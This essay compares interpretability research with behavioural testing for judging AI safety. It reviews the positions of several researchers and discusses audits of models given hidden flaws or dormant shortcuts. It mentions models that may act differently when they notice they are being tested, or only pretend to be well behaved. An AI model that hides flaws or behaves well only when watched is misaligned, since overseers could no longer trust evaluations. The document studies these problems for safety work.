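If a model recommends ten million drug doses and gets 10,000 wrong, people may die, whereas the same number of errors in ten million draft emails would waste only a little of the users' time. Checking can reduce the harm. If pharmacists catch nine in ten of the wrong doses, 1,000 remain. A company can also limit what a model is allowed to do, release it gradually and watch for failures in real use, where the model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. It is reasonable to rely on an unexplained model where testing matches use and people can catch or tolerate its failures. The case for relying on one is much weaker when it acts alone in unfamiliar situations where a single failure could be catastrophic.

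### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability can make up for the weaknesses of testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that testing behaviour alone cannot rule out deception or hidden goals, and that it is unacceptable to remain ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal most of a model's problems before release, and sets 2027 as Anthropic's target for reliably detecting them.

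Amodei cites an exercise in which one group at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to its training data. The exercise therefore does not show that reading a model's internals would be enough to find a flaw if nobody knew where it came from.

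Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has become less ambitious about its methods. In late 2025, he and his team announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start from a safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders contributed to this change. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful. The team still values partial understanding and regards the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a good example of it.

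Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that detailed reverse-engineering will ever work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that years of effort have produced little of practical value, and that a network with hundreds of billions of parameters may have no accurate explanation short enough for a person to understand. Hendrycks still supports looking inside models, but prefers to work from the top down, for instance by finding a direction in the activations that represents honesty and monitoring it without tracing the circuits behind it.

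Others defend the goal of complete understanding. Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that knowing the mechanism helps most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be either well behaved or only pretending to be. He also expects this understanding to carry over to future models better than a tool built for one problem. As evidence of progress, he points to small models trained with most of their connections set to zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But such models take far more computing power to train, and nobody has shown that the approach works at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

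Some defenders also argue that research should not be judged by its immediate uses, since Newton could not have predicted what people would build with his laws of motion. This is a fair reason to fund some open-ended research, but it does not help a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model.

### The evidence that divides them

The disagreement is partly about how to interpret the same results. Nanda's side can point out that the Sonnet 4.5 audit found a weakness in Anthropic's tests without a complete explanation of the model. The directions derived from contrasting prompts also support Hendrycks's top-down approach. But in longer test conversations, steering with either one of these directions or one sparse-autoencoder feature increased several kinds of misbehaviour, so the audit doesn't settle which method is better. Gao's side can reply that Anthropic still doesn't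 know how awareness of a test affects the model's behaviour. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody can be sure that the steering suppressed only that awareness.

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude from sparse autoencoders doing worse than ordinary probes. Nanda's team took this as a reason to use simpler methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott see such results as part of a long series of disappointments. Defenders of full understanding can answer that the results show only the faults of one tool.

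The bracket models with a dormant shortcut are the best argument for seeking a complete explanation of how a model works. But testing exposed that shortcut, and researchers have never come close to completely explaining a large model. For now, developers looking for such shortcuts in large models have to rely on broader testing and on tools that explain only part of a model.

Barez and colleagues observe that many researchers assume understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, but that this assumption is "largely untested". They also ask whether people could do the same safety tasks just as well without interpretability, and say the field most urgently needs better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks.

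The most direct way to compare testing outputs with examining activations would be to give several teams the same models with hidden flaws, and let only some teams examine the activations as well as the outputs. In a small version of this test, natural language autoencoders made an auditing agent more successful. That supports using partial tools, but the agent still failed in most attempts, so it cannot certify that a model is safe. A stronger comparison would use many models and flaws that ordinary tests do not trigger, and would check whether tracing circuits in detail finds more of these flaws than simple probes do.
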